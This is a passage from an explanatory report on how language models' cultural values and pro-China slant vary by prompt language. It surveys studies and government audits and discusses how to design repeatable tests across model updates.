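If models store different values with each language, asking in Danish should produce answers more like those of Danes. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural* with three OpenAI models and three of Google's Gemma models. They told each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down the responses, rather than give its own opinion. The prompts didn't name a country. They then correlated the share of imaginary people in favour of each topic with the share of real people in favour.

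In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to local opinion, and in Danish three were. In Portuguese, where the local comparison was with Portugal and Brazil, none were. In English, all six matched the United States better than other English-speaking countries. Language therefore helped in some cases, but the match was weak everywhere, with the highest correlations around 0.4. Most pairs of countries in the survey correlated with each other at 0.7 to 0.95, so another country's opinions would usually be a better guide to local opinion than any of these models were.

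Better language skills didn't reliably bring a model's answers closer to people's views. More capable Gemma models came closer in all four languages, but more capable OpenAI models clearly came closer only in English and moved further away in Dutch. These trends are tentative because each family included only three models. Whether a model gave similar answers when asked about a topic again was a stronger predictor of how well it matched people's views. Rystrøm and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to translate the prompts and label the answers, so its weaknesses in Danish or Dutch could have affected the scores.

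Tests of newer models gave no more support for relying on language alone to match local answers. Wedgwood and colleagues asked their questions in English, then tried four other kinds of prompt in seven languages. One changed only the language. The other three also named a country and either said the user lived there, asked the model to play someone from there, or asked it to predict the answer of someone who lived there. The table shows how much closer each kind of prompt brought the model's answers to those of the people surveyed. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

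| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language changed the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average, but only Gemini's moved closer to those of local people. Asking for a prediction narrowed the gap with local people most for three models. With that method, GPT-5.4 still closed only about a fifth of its original gap of 0.343, though part of that gap could never close with single answers. Gemini's result is less certain than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions, with many refusals in Arabic.

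Predictions improved most for countries that differ sharply from English-speaking ones, such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and on subjects such as belief in God. They improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States. Trust in institutions was harder to predict than religion. GPT-5.4, for instance, did not predict the unusually high trust that people in China reported. The models' predictions seem to reflect a country's broad reputation better than its details.

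Models made for one language had no clear advantage. When asked to predict local answers, Jais, an Arabic model, moved away from them (−0.022), while the four general models moved closer by 0.036 to 0.121. Airavata, a Hindi model, roughly matched Claude on India but trailed the other three general models. Both local models are much smaller than the general ones, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from local training.

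Eriksson and colleagues found a clearer benefit from local languages, but in a different task. They named the society in every prompt and asked for its average rating, then repeated 30 scenarios in the survey languages of 16 societies. The average correlation with the real differences between societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The predicted differences, which had been much too small, also grew. But when they combined four societies with four languages, the added differences were more accurate for only two of the four models. Using a local language can therefore slightly improve predictions when the prompt already names the country, but it can't replace naming the country.

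### Answers that change with the format

These comparisons assume that a model has fairly stable values to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five leading models, using 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, so that a list started with "not at all important" instead of "very important", and varied whether they asked for an option's number or its text. Such changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

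Leaving out a neutral option can also create an apparent bias. In an experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in different countries, and its choices seemed to favor some nationalities over others. Khan and colleagues later found a similar ranking when they gave the model four options with no midpoint. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

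Indirect tests were unstable too. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite job cover letters to express opposite cultural values, then asked models which version they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions.

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the noise for each model on each question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between prompts) / variation between models.

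For example, a model's answers might vary by 0.2 between repeats and 0.6 between prompts, while the models' average answers differ by 0.5. The ratio would then be (0.2 + 0.6)/0.5 = 1.6, so a single test couldn't reliably distinguish that model from the rest. The measured ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). A friendlier or more combative system prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

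The 42% figure is stronger evidence against ranking models by their cultural position than against the shared Western lean, because the "signal" in the ratio is the difference between models. If every model gave nearly the same Swedish-sounding answer, the signal would be tiny and the ratio high, even though all the models would be clearly far from a country like Egypt.

Didenko and colleagues partly answer the charge of instability. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 224 everyday dilemmas, which three experts screened. Each dilemma has two defensible options, closer to opposite ends of a cultural axis. Twenty models answered the dilemmas, and eleven of them also answered in Russian. Scores depended heavily on the role the prompt assigned. On average, models chose secular options or "emancipative" ones, which favour autonomy and equality, 57% of the time when acting as an agent for someone and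 80% of the time when judging another person's behaviour. Changing from English to Russian moved scores by only about 3 or 4 points on average. The models also ranked similarly in both languages, with correlations of 0.90 on one axis and 0.79 on the other.

A stable ranking doesn't prove that the test measures values. The researchers kept the order of the options fixed, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas they could classify automatically. A model that simply favoured the second option would therefore have scored high in both languages, which is the concern Khan and colleagues had. No people have taken the test, so it can't show whose values a model shares. Asking every question in both orders and averaging the results would remove much of the order problem, but it would double the number of questions.

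Khan and colleagues don't conclude that all such evaluations are invalid. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results. Some doubt would remain even then. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which the values models expressed in tests only weakly predicted what they did in realistic situations.

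### Tests of local knowledge written by residents

Knowledge tests measure how accurately a model answers questions about local life, rather than what values it expresses. Residents supply the answer key. The translated quizzes described earlier use the same question in every language, such as who wrote *Hamlet*. The questions in knowledge tests come from life in each place, so a resident of Addis Ababa might ask what a host serves with coffee.

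BLEnD and CulturalBench are two widely used tests of cultural knowledge. As Didenko and colleagues describe them, BLEnD covers 16 countries and 13 languages, with material prepared by native speakers and five annotators for each question, while CulturalBench has 1,696 questions, keeping only those on which at least four of five annotators agreed. This rule removes one person's mistakes, but it also removes customs that differ between regions, classes or generations, so CulturalBench tests knowledge of only the widely shared parts of a culture.

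Scores are difficult to compare between countries because each country has its own questions. A lower score for Ethiopia than for Spain could mean that the model knows less about Ethiopia or that the Ethiopian questions are harder. Giving the questions to other residents of each country helps, since a model score of 60% is close to a residents' score of 65% but far below one of 95%. CulturalBench reports such a human score.

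*MSQA* (2026), a test from ByteDance and its partners, has 1,064 questions written from local sources in 11 language groups. The researchers tested 21 leading models five times each. Models that did well on ordinary multilingual tests could do much worse on these questions. The models were often highly confident about unfamiliar cultures, and they sometimes answered a question correctly in one run but not in another. Looking up information gave limited and uneven help with obscure local facts. *CultureScope* (2025), which tested knowledge of Spanish and Chinese cultures, likewise concludes that knowing the language is not enough and that longer reasoning doesn't reliably make up for missing facts.

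The survey of everyday behaviour also works as a knowledge test, because Eriksson and colleagues asked models to predict how people in each society had answered. Each of the 150 scenarios paired one of 15 kinds of behaviour with one of ten situations, and ratings ran from −2.5 to 2.5.

| Model | Predicted differences between societies, as a share of the real ones | Average correlation with the real pattern | Average error in points |
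|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.85 |

All four models greatly underestimated the differences between societies and were poor at predicting which were stricter about a given behaviour. Claude had the smallest average error but the lowest correlation. It was good at estimating how acceptable a behaviour is in general but no better than the others at telling societies apart. Reporting only the average error would make Claude seem the most culturally aware.

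The models predicted people's answers about kissing and flirting much more accurately than their answers about talking or reading a newspaper. Accuracy was closely related to how often people called a behaviour vulgar. One explanation is that people write openly about where a public kiss gives offence, while rules about conversation usually go unstated. Many of the people surveyed were students, but telling GPT-5 to predict students' answers hardly improved its accuracy.

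Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own predictions for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But Americans' actual ratings ranked only between fourth and 24th closest of the 90 societies. The default ratings therefore reflect the model's idea of Americans, which differs somewhat from how Americans answered the survey.

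### Default names, food and families

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for a wedding speech or a bedtime story than to ask it to rate their country's manners, and the model must fill in details they leave out. Researchers can test which details a model defaults to by giving it a sentence with a gap and comparing the probabilities it assigns to a local word and a foreign one. In an invented Arabic example, the choices for "My grandmother is cooking ___ for the whole family" might be *maqluba*, a Levantine rice dish, and lasagne. Naous and colleagues used this kind of substitution in 2024 and found that models often defaulted to Western content in Arabic. Models trained only on Arabic did so too, as Nguyen and Ahmad note, so English training text can't be the only cause.

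The same idea works for longer texts. A researcher could ask for 100 stories in Arabic and 100 in English about a young woman offered a job abroad, count how many characters have local names and how many live with their parents, and record whom the woman consults. These results need a local baseline, such as stories by local writers. Without one, a model that put stereotyped local details in every story would seem the most culturally aware.

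Advice can reveal assumptions about family more directly. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) describes an audit in which three models answered ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?", for users in ten countries. Two other models scored how far the advice favoured the individual or the group, for comparison with the World Values Survey. On the survey's scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), Nigeria scores 1.94, China 2.55, the United States 3.52 and Japan 4.07. Cultural psychologists have often described Japan as more collectivist than the United States, so whether the same advice to a Japanese user counts as too individualist or not individualist enough could depend on the baseline.

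### GPT and ERNIE in Chinese and English

The best-known study of habits of thought across languages is *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). It gave GPT and Baidu's ERNIE standard tests from cultural psychology in Chinese and English.

Some tests measured social orientation, which is whether people see themselves mainly as separate individuals or as members of a group. The models rated statements about the individual and the group, and chose a picture showing how much the self overlaps with others. The other tests measured cognitive style. An analytic thinker focuses on an object and applies formal rules, while a holistic thinker pays more attention to context. The researchers asked the models whether a person's character or circumstances better explained their behaviour, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and how likely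 a situation was to change.

Both models gave more group-oriented and holistic answers in Chinese than in English. This matches differences psychologists have reported between Chinese and American people. MIT Sloan (2025), the business school where Lu works, reports that the language also affected practical writing such as advertising slogans.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute that these are stable tendencies. They point out that the original tests had few questions, with only four each on reasoning and on expectations of change. Because Lu and colleagues hadn't released their materials, Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four experiments and gave them to eight newer models. They found no overall effect of language in any experiment. In a separate picture test, only ERNIE's answers differed by language.

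Their rerun isn't a clean test of the original claim. They required a reason for every answer, which Khan and colleagues had found can change a model's preferences. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could easily have removed a difference caused by language. They also used newer models, which may behave differently from those in the original study.

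Sun and Wang's results also show more differences between languages than their conclusion suggests. Of 32 combinations of model and experiment, seven showed a significant effect, when chance would produce one or two. But no model showed an effect in every experiment, and Claude, Gemini and Grok showed none. The evidence fits occasional differences on particular tasks better than a general switch from an American to a Chinese way of thinking.

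### Claude's expressed values in 20 languages

Psychological tests are very different from how people ordinarily use chatbots. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, studied real conversations instead. It sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task, such as advice or feedback. The sample covered three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude's website, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

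Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each of its own answers. The researchers then reduced these values to four axes, based on which ones tended to occur together. One axis runs from warmth to rigour. Conversations near the warm end contain more positive framing and encouragement, and those near the rigorous end contain more accuracy and precision. More of one usually meant less of the other, though an answer can be both warm and rigorous.

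| Axis | Language furthest towards the first end | Language furthest towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi and Arabic | English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

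The comparison controls for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so a higher share of requests for emotional support in Hindi shouldn't explain the result. It doesn't control for age, profession or region, which Anthropic names as possible influences. The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, so two languages could score alike on all four and still differ.

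Claude also did the labelling, which is a problem because Hindi has respectful forms of "you" that English lacks. If Claude counts them as warmth, part of the gap comes from grammar. Blind graders who speak both languages could check this by judging whether the criticism of a business plan is milder in Hindi. Anthropic doesn't know which properties of the training data cause the differences. It also had no survey of what Hindi or Russian speakers consider normal, so the study shows that Claude's manner varies by language, but not that it matches the manners of each language's speakers.

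### What should a chatbot match?

Wedgwood and colleagues state that greater cultural alignment, meaning a closer match to survey answers, doesn't make a model morally or politically correct. Whether a closer match is desirable depends on whether a chatbot should reflect the local majority, hold the same values everywhere or follow the individual user.

The case for matching local majorities is strongest when people have to use a chatbot's advice in dealing with others. A manager in Jakarta who asks how to correct an older colleague needs an answer that fits an Indonesian office. Didenko and colleagues add that companies and governments already use models in hiring and customer service, where foreign assumptions can lead to decisions that local people find wrong. Some governments fund their own models partly for this reason.

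But not everyone in a country shares the majority's view. Suppose 70% of a country's people say that homosexuality is never justified, and a young gay man there asks how to tell his parents. He needs a model that knows what most people around him think, but one that agreed with them would serve him badly. A model can predict a norm without adopting it, which is one reason to test knowledge and values separately.

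A chatbot that held the same values everywhere would protect him, give the Hindi and Russian business plans the same verdict, and let users know what to expect. The objection is that someone must choose those values, and models' current defaults are closer to the values of rich Western countries than to those of most others. A critic could say that a single standard would spread the values of a few American companies to everyone else. A defender could reply that a value's origin doesn't settle whether it is right, and that people in every country disagree about their own majority's values.

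Adapting to the individual user avoids treating anyone as a national average. An Arabic speaker may be devout or an atheist, and may live in Rabat or Rotterdam, so language alone is a poor guide to a user's beliefs or location. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* summarises work by Bravansky and colleagues, who argue that cultural alignment should develop through interaction instead of being fixed in advance by a dataset. However, a chatbot has little information about a user at the start of a conversation, and learning more means collecting personal information. A model that adapts too readily may also tell people what they want to hear.

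Much of the disagreement seems to depend on which questions each side has in mind. Few people would object if a chatbot gave different advice on what to wear to a funeral in Seoul and in Accra, but many would object if its view on whether a daughter should go to university depended on the language of the question. Harder cases fall in between, such as how much weight a student should give to her parents' wishes when she chooses a career.

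Anthropic's published principles for Claude name core values such as warmth and honesty but don't specify how they should vary by language. The company says deciding this would require understanding and weighing the views of each language's speakers. A survey could show what kinds of variation speakers want, but they will disagree, so someone would still have to decide how much weight to give the minority.

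## Repeat tests as models are updated

A chatbot can keep its name while the model behind it changes. A model snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually identified by a date. OpenAI, for example, has let programmers request either the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" or plain "gpt-4o", which the company occasionally redirects to a newer snapshot. People who use the app usually can't choose or even see the snapshot. If a chatbot's Chinese and English answers differ less in autumn than in spring, a new snapshot is only one possible reason.

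### Why two tests give different results

Chance alone can change a result, because a chatbot words its answers partly at random. The developer may also have replaced the model snapshot, or kept it and changed the hidden instructions, the filters or the search tool. If the chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds will change too. The researchers may also have changed their scoring, for instance by switching to a newer judge.

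A researcher can separate these causes by saving the exact questions, the name of the model snapshot and every answer from the first test. In an invented example, a team asks a chatbot the same 200 questions about China in Chinese in March and September, and the share of answers with state-aligned framing falls from 30% to 18%.

| Answers | Judge | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot, March | Old | 30% |
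| Old snapshot, March | New | 23% |
| Old snapshot, rerun in September | New | 19% |
| New snapshot, September | New | 18% |

Rescoring the saved March answers with the new judge lowers the figure by 7 points, which is more than half of the improvement. Rerunning the old snapshot in September lowers it by another 4 points. If five runs on the same day all fall between 18% and 20%, chance is unlikely to explain that drop, and the team should look for a new filter or instruction. The new snapshot accounts for only the last point, which is within the range of the repeated runs, so a report that only compared 30% with 18% would have greatly overstated how much the developer had improved the model.

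The new judge may differ from the old one more on some answers than on others, so the team should also use the old judge to grade the September answers. That isn't always possible, because companies withdraw old snapshots, including ones researchers use as judges. If people grade a sample of answers, later studies can check any new judge against the same human grades.

Repeated runs measure only the random variation in answers to the same prompts. Rewording a prompt causes much more variation, so the questions must keep the same wording from one test to the next.

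### Instructions and refusal rules

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) of the evaluation company Vals AI tested how much instructions can change the answers of the same model. He asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of political questions in five language versions. In some runs, a hidden instruction told the model that a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan was using it internally. Some models were more favourable to China when told the company was in mainland China than when told it was in the United States. Requiring a yes-or-no answer also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and led the models to reason more often about what they were expected to do in the test. When Ozerov ran Chinese models inside programs for coding agents, they typically refused less and endorsed official positions less often.

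A developer could therefore change a chatbot's slant by rewriting its instructions. The slant could also appear to change if a researcher allowed free-text answers in the first test but asked for one-word answers in the second.

How refusals are scored can also reverse the direction of a trend, as it did in NewsGuard's audits. On a scale from −1 (least pro-China) to 1 (most pro-China), Ozerov let readers choose whether a refusal counts as 0, counts as 1 or is excluded. The choice matters most for DeepSeek's latest model, which still refused many political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead.

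### ChatGPT in 2023

An early dispute about ChatGPT concerned the choice of test questions. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tested composite numbers, the March snapshot called nearly all of them prime, while the June snapshot called them composite. The model's usual answer had changed, but there was little evidence that either version could tell prime numbers from composite ones.

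The scoring caused a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code and the test didn't remove them.

The behaviour did change in both cases, and a user who pasted the code straight into a program would have noticed. But the change was wrongly read as a loss of ability. A political test can fail in the same way if all its statements favour one government. A model that became more likely to reject any statement would then appear less slanted, and the error would show only if the test also included statements that favour the other side.

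### The Nature audits on the models of 2026

*Model Audit* repeats the audits from the *Nature* study that traced slant to state media, this time on nine newer models. The same team tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, and Grok 4 and 4.3. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English.

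That is good evidence that the gap outlasted several generations of models, but it doesn't show whether the gap grew or shrank, because the two tests were scored differently. In the original audit, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus 3 judged the Claude models, so each graded some of its own answers. The rerun averages the scores of six judges. Four of them (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) are also among the models tested, but each accounts for only a sixth of the average. The rerun also drops refused questions, which usually counted as losses in the original.

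The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the refusal rule could matter. Its Chinese answers won 59% of the comparisons on China, and it refused 22.5% of all the prompts in at least one language. If it refused the China prompts at the same rate, its win rate under the original rule would be between about 46% and 68%. The low figure assumes that all the refusals were in Chinese, since each would lose to an English answer, and the high figure assumes that they were all in English. The true range is probably narrower, because many refusals concerned leaders of other countries. Anyone could calculate the real figure by using the published code to restore the original rule. To measure a trend, the researchers would also have to give the old models' saved answers to the new judges.

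As part of the rerun, the team repeated the original memorisation test, which does not use judges. The newer models completed far more phrases than the old ones, and they still completed official phrases at least as often as phrases from ordinary web text. This suggests that official wording remains in their training data.

*Cross-National Audit* repeated the comparison of 37 countries, using about 135 prompts for each. The link with press freedom held, with a correlation of −0.89 for the newer models.

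The scores of individual models are harder to compare. A panel of six judges graded seven of the models, but only one judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, graded DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The full panel graded their predecessors, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4, so any difference between the generations could come from the change in judges. Using GPT-OSS-120B's grades for all four would remove this problem.

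Refusal rates in *Cross-National Audit* ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the two models' scores are based on rather different sets of questions. The search for refusals used only Chinese and English phrases, so it would miss a refusal in Thai or Turkish unless it ran on the English translation.

Ozerov's October 2026 test adds newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger for the Chinese models. Answers in traditional Chinese were slightly less favourable than those in simplified Chinese. The rerun found a gap in all its models rather than most, but Ozerov used different questions and a different scale, so this isn't evidence that the gap has begun to close.

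### A small gap with a strong slant

DeepSeek V4 Pro's 59% is lower than the 88.2% for Claude Opus 3 in the original audit, but only because V4 Pro's English answers favour China too. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that V4 Pro is more balanced. In English, for example, it called China's legal system "fundamentally fair and just".

To see this in numbers, the researchers compared different models' answers in the same language. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players, which gives each competitor a strength s:

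probability that A beats B = s_A/(s_A + s_B).

Here, a model "wins" if its answer is more favourable to China than its opponent's. V4 Pro ranked first in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model, so it would win about 98% of the time against an average opponent.

The same reasoning applies to one model over time. In this invented example, two possible updates shrink the gap by the same amount on a scale from −1 (critical of China) to 1 (favourable).

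| Version | English | Chinese | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Update that changes the Chinese answers | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.25 |
| Update that changes the English answers | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

An audit that measured only the gap between English and Chinese answers would give both updates the same result, although one made the model more critical of China and the other made it more favourable. Researchers can tell the two updates apart by comparing the new answers in each language with the old ones.

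### Two versions of the Taiwan sovereignty test

Published results can change even when the models have not. In February 2026, the Taiwan sovereignty test used ten questions to give each of 17 models a score out of ten in traditional Chinese and another in English. Two versions of the paper report different scores for the same test.

| Model | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 in both languages | 7 in both languages |
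| Gemini 3 Pro | Well ahead of its predecessor | 6 in both languages, no better than Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 in Chinese, 1 in English | 1 in both languages |

The version with the lower scores appears to be the later one, because it contains material left over from the other. For example, it says DeepSeek R1 did worse than DeepSeek Chat in Chinese, with a score of 0 against 5, but elsewhere it gives DeepSeek Chat a score of 1.

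The revision reverses two conclusions. The earlier version reports that the newest models were improving and that only GPT-5.2 and the older, smaller GPT-4o Mini had perfect scores. In the later version, only GPT-4o Mini has one. The later version also drops the finding that DeepSeek Chat followed Beijing more closely in English than in Chinese, and argues instead that Chinese developers apply the same restrictions in both languages. The earlier figures are therefore no longer a sound basis for claims about messages aimed at foreign readers.

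The later version's findings, discussion and limitations sections give no reason for the new scores. Stricter grading would explain why GPT-5.2 lost three points in both languages, and ambiguous answers required human judgement, according to the paper. A new set of answers could also have lowered both scores. The project has published its raw answers and their grades, so an independent grader could regrade them all under one set of rules.

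Its abstract still states that 15 of the 17 models showed measurable language bias, but at most 14 could have if bias means passing a question in one language and failing it in the other. GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages, and Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed every question in both. Five other models had equal totals in the two languages.

Ten questions are also too few to establish most differences. The test used McNemar's formula, which considers only the questions whose result changed:

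χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

Here b is the number of questions passed only in Chinese, and c the number passed only in English. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 8 in Chinese and 10 in English, so b is 0, c is 2 and χ² is 2. If language made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this uneven about 16% of the time by this formula. A researcher can use the same formula to compare two versions of a model. Even GPT-5.2's drop from 10 to 7 gives a χ² of 3 and a probability of about 8%, above the usual limit of 5%.

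### The US government's evaluations

Official tests could provide a steadier record. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* describes a government memo on how the State and Commerce Departments asked Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English. The published results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

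In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models did. The test used 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

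In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI calls this censorship, though the score measures state-aligned framing rather than refusals.

CAISI's scores for slant in Chinese models rose from 12% to 26% in three months, but it had enlarged both the set of questions and the list of narratives, and it warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Models can be compared within the December test, where Kimi scored about the same in Chinese as DeepSeek R1-0528, a model from May 2025. CAISI tested GPT-5 and two versions of DeepSeek R1 in both rounds. Their weights or snapshots hadn't changed, so the difference between each model's two scores would show roughly how much the new questions alone had affected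 the results.

Later evaluations don't continue the series. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities and cost but not its narratives, so there is no official figure to compare with that model's unusual result in the rerun of the audits. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, so it can't show whether the wide language gap in Kimi K2 persisted in K3.

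These evaluations also have a political purpose. In NIST's announcement, the Commerce Secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That makes it more important that outsiders can repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

### What a repeatable study records

A study should give the model snapshot and the date of each answer, not just the product's name and the month of the test. It should also say whether the researchers used an app, the developer's own interface or another company that hosts the model. In the Taiwan sovereignty test, for example, the researchers used OpenRouter for every model.

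Open models are easier to retest because anyone can keep a copy of the parameters, but the results still depend on how researchers run them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's parameters and ran the model on its own servers. It recorded that it used a compressed version, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because the developer seemed to serve that version to users. To check its setup, it reproduced the developer's scores on two public tests. Leaving out a prompt that the developer recommends lowered scores on mathematics tests by 5% to 10%. CAISI warns that the developer's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. Results on political refusals could differ there too.

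The record should include all instructions, the temperature and effort settings, the required answer format and, if search was on, the pages the chatbot retrieved. Researchers should also save full answers and error messages, rather than listing both errors and refusals as "failed", because the two can have different causes. When the Taiwan test asked Qwen3 Max whether Taiwan is a country, the server returned an error code instead of an answer. That points to a filter outside the model, which the company could change quickly, whereas a written refusal may come from the model itself.

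A later team must also know how the researchers scored the answers, including which model snapshot they used as judge, what instructions they gave it, which program translated the answers and how they counted refusals. It helps to include at least one old model in each new test, as Ozerov did by running DeepSeek R1 alongside DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the same questions and judge.

Academic papers take longer to publish than new models take to replace old ones. The *Nature* team ran its original audits in 2023 and 2024 and published in 2026, so its figures for GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 3 describe products that few people now use. Government testers have been faster. CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, in four languages, five weeks after the model's release, and its narrower report on Kimi K3 one week after release. Academic researchers can shorten the delay by releasing their questions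 and code with the first draft, so that others can test new snapshots while the paper is under review.
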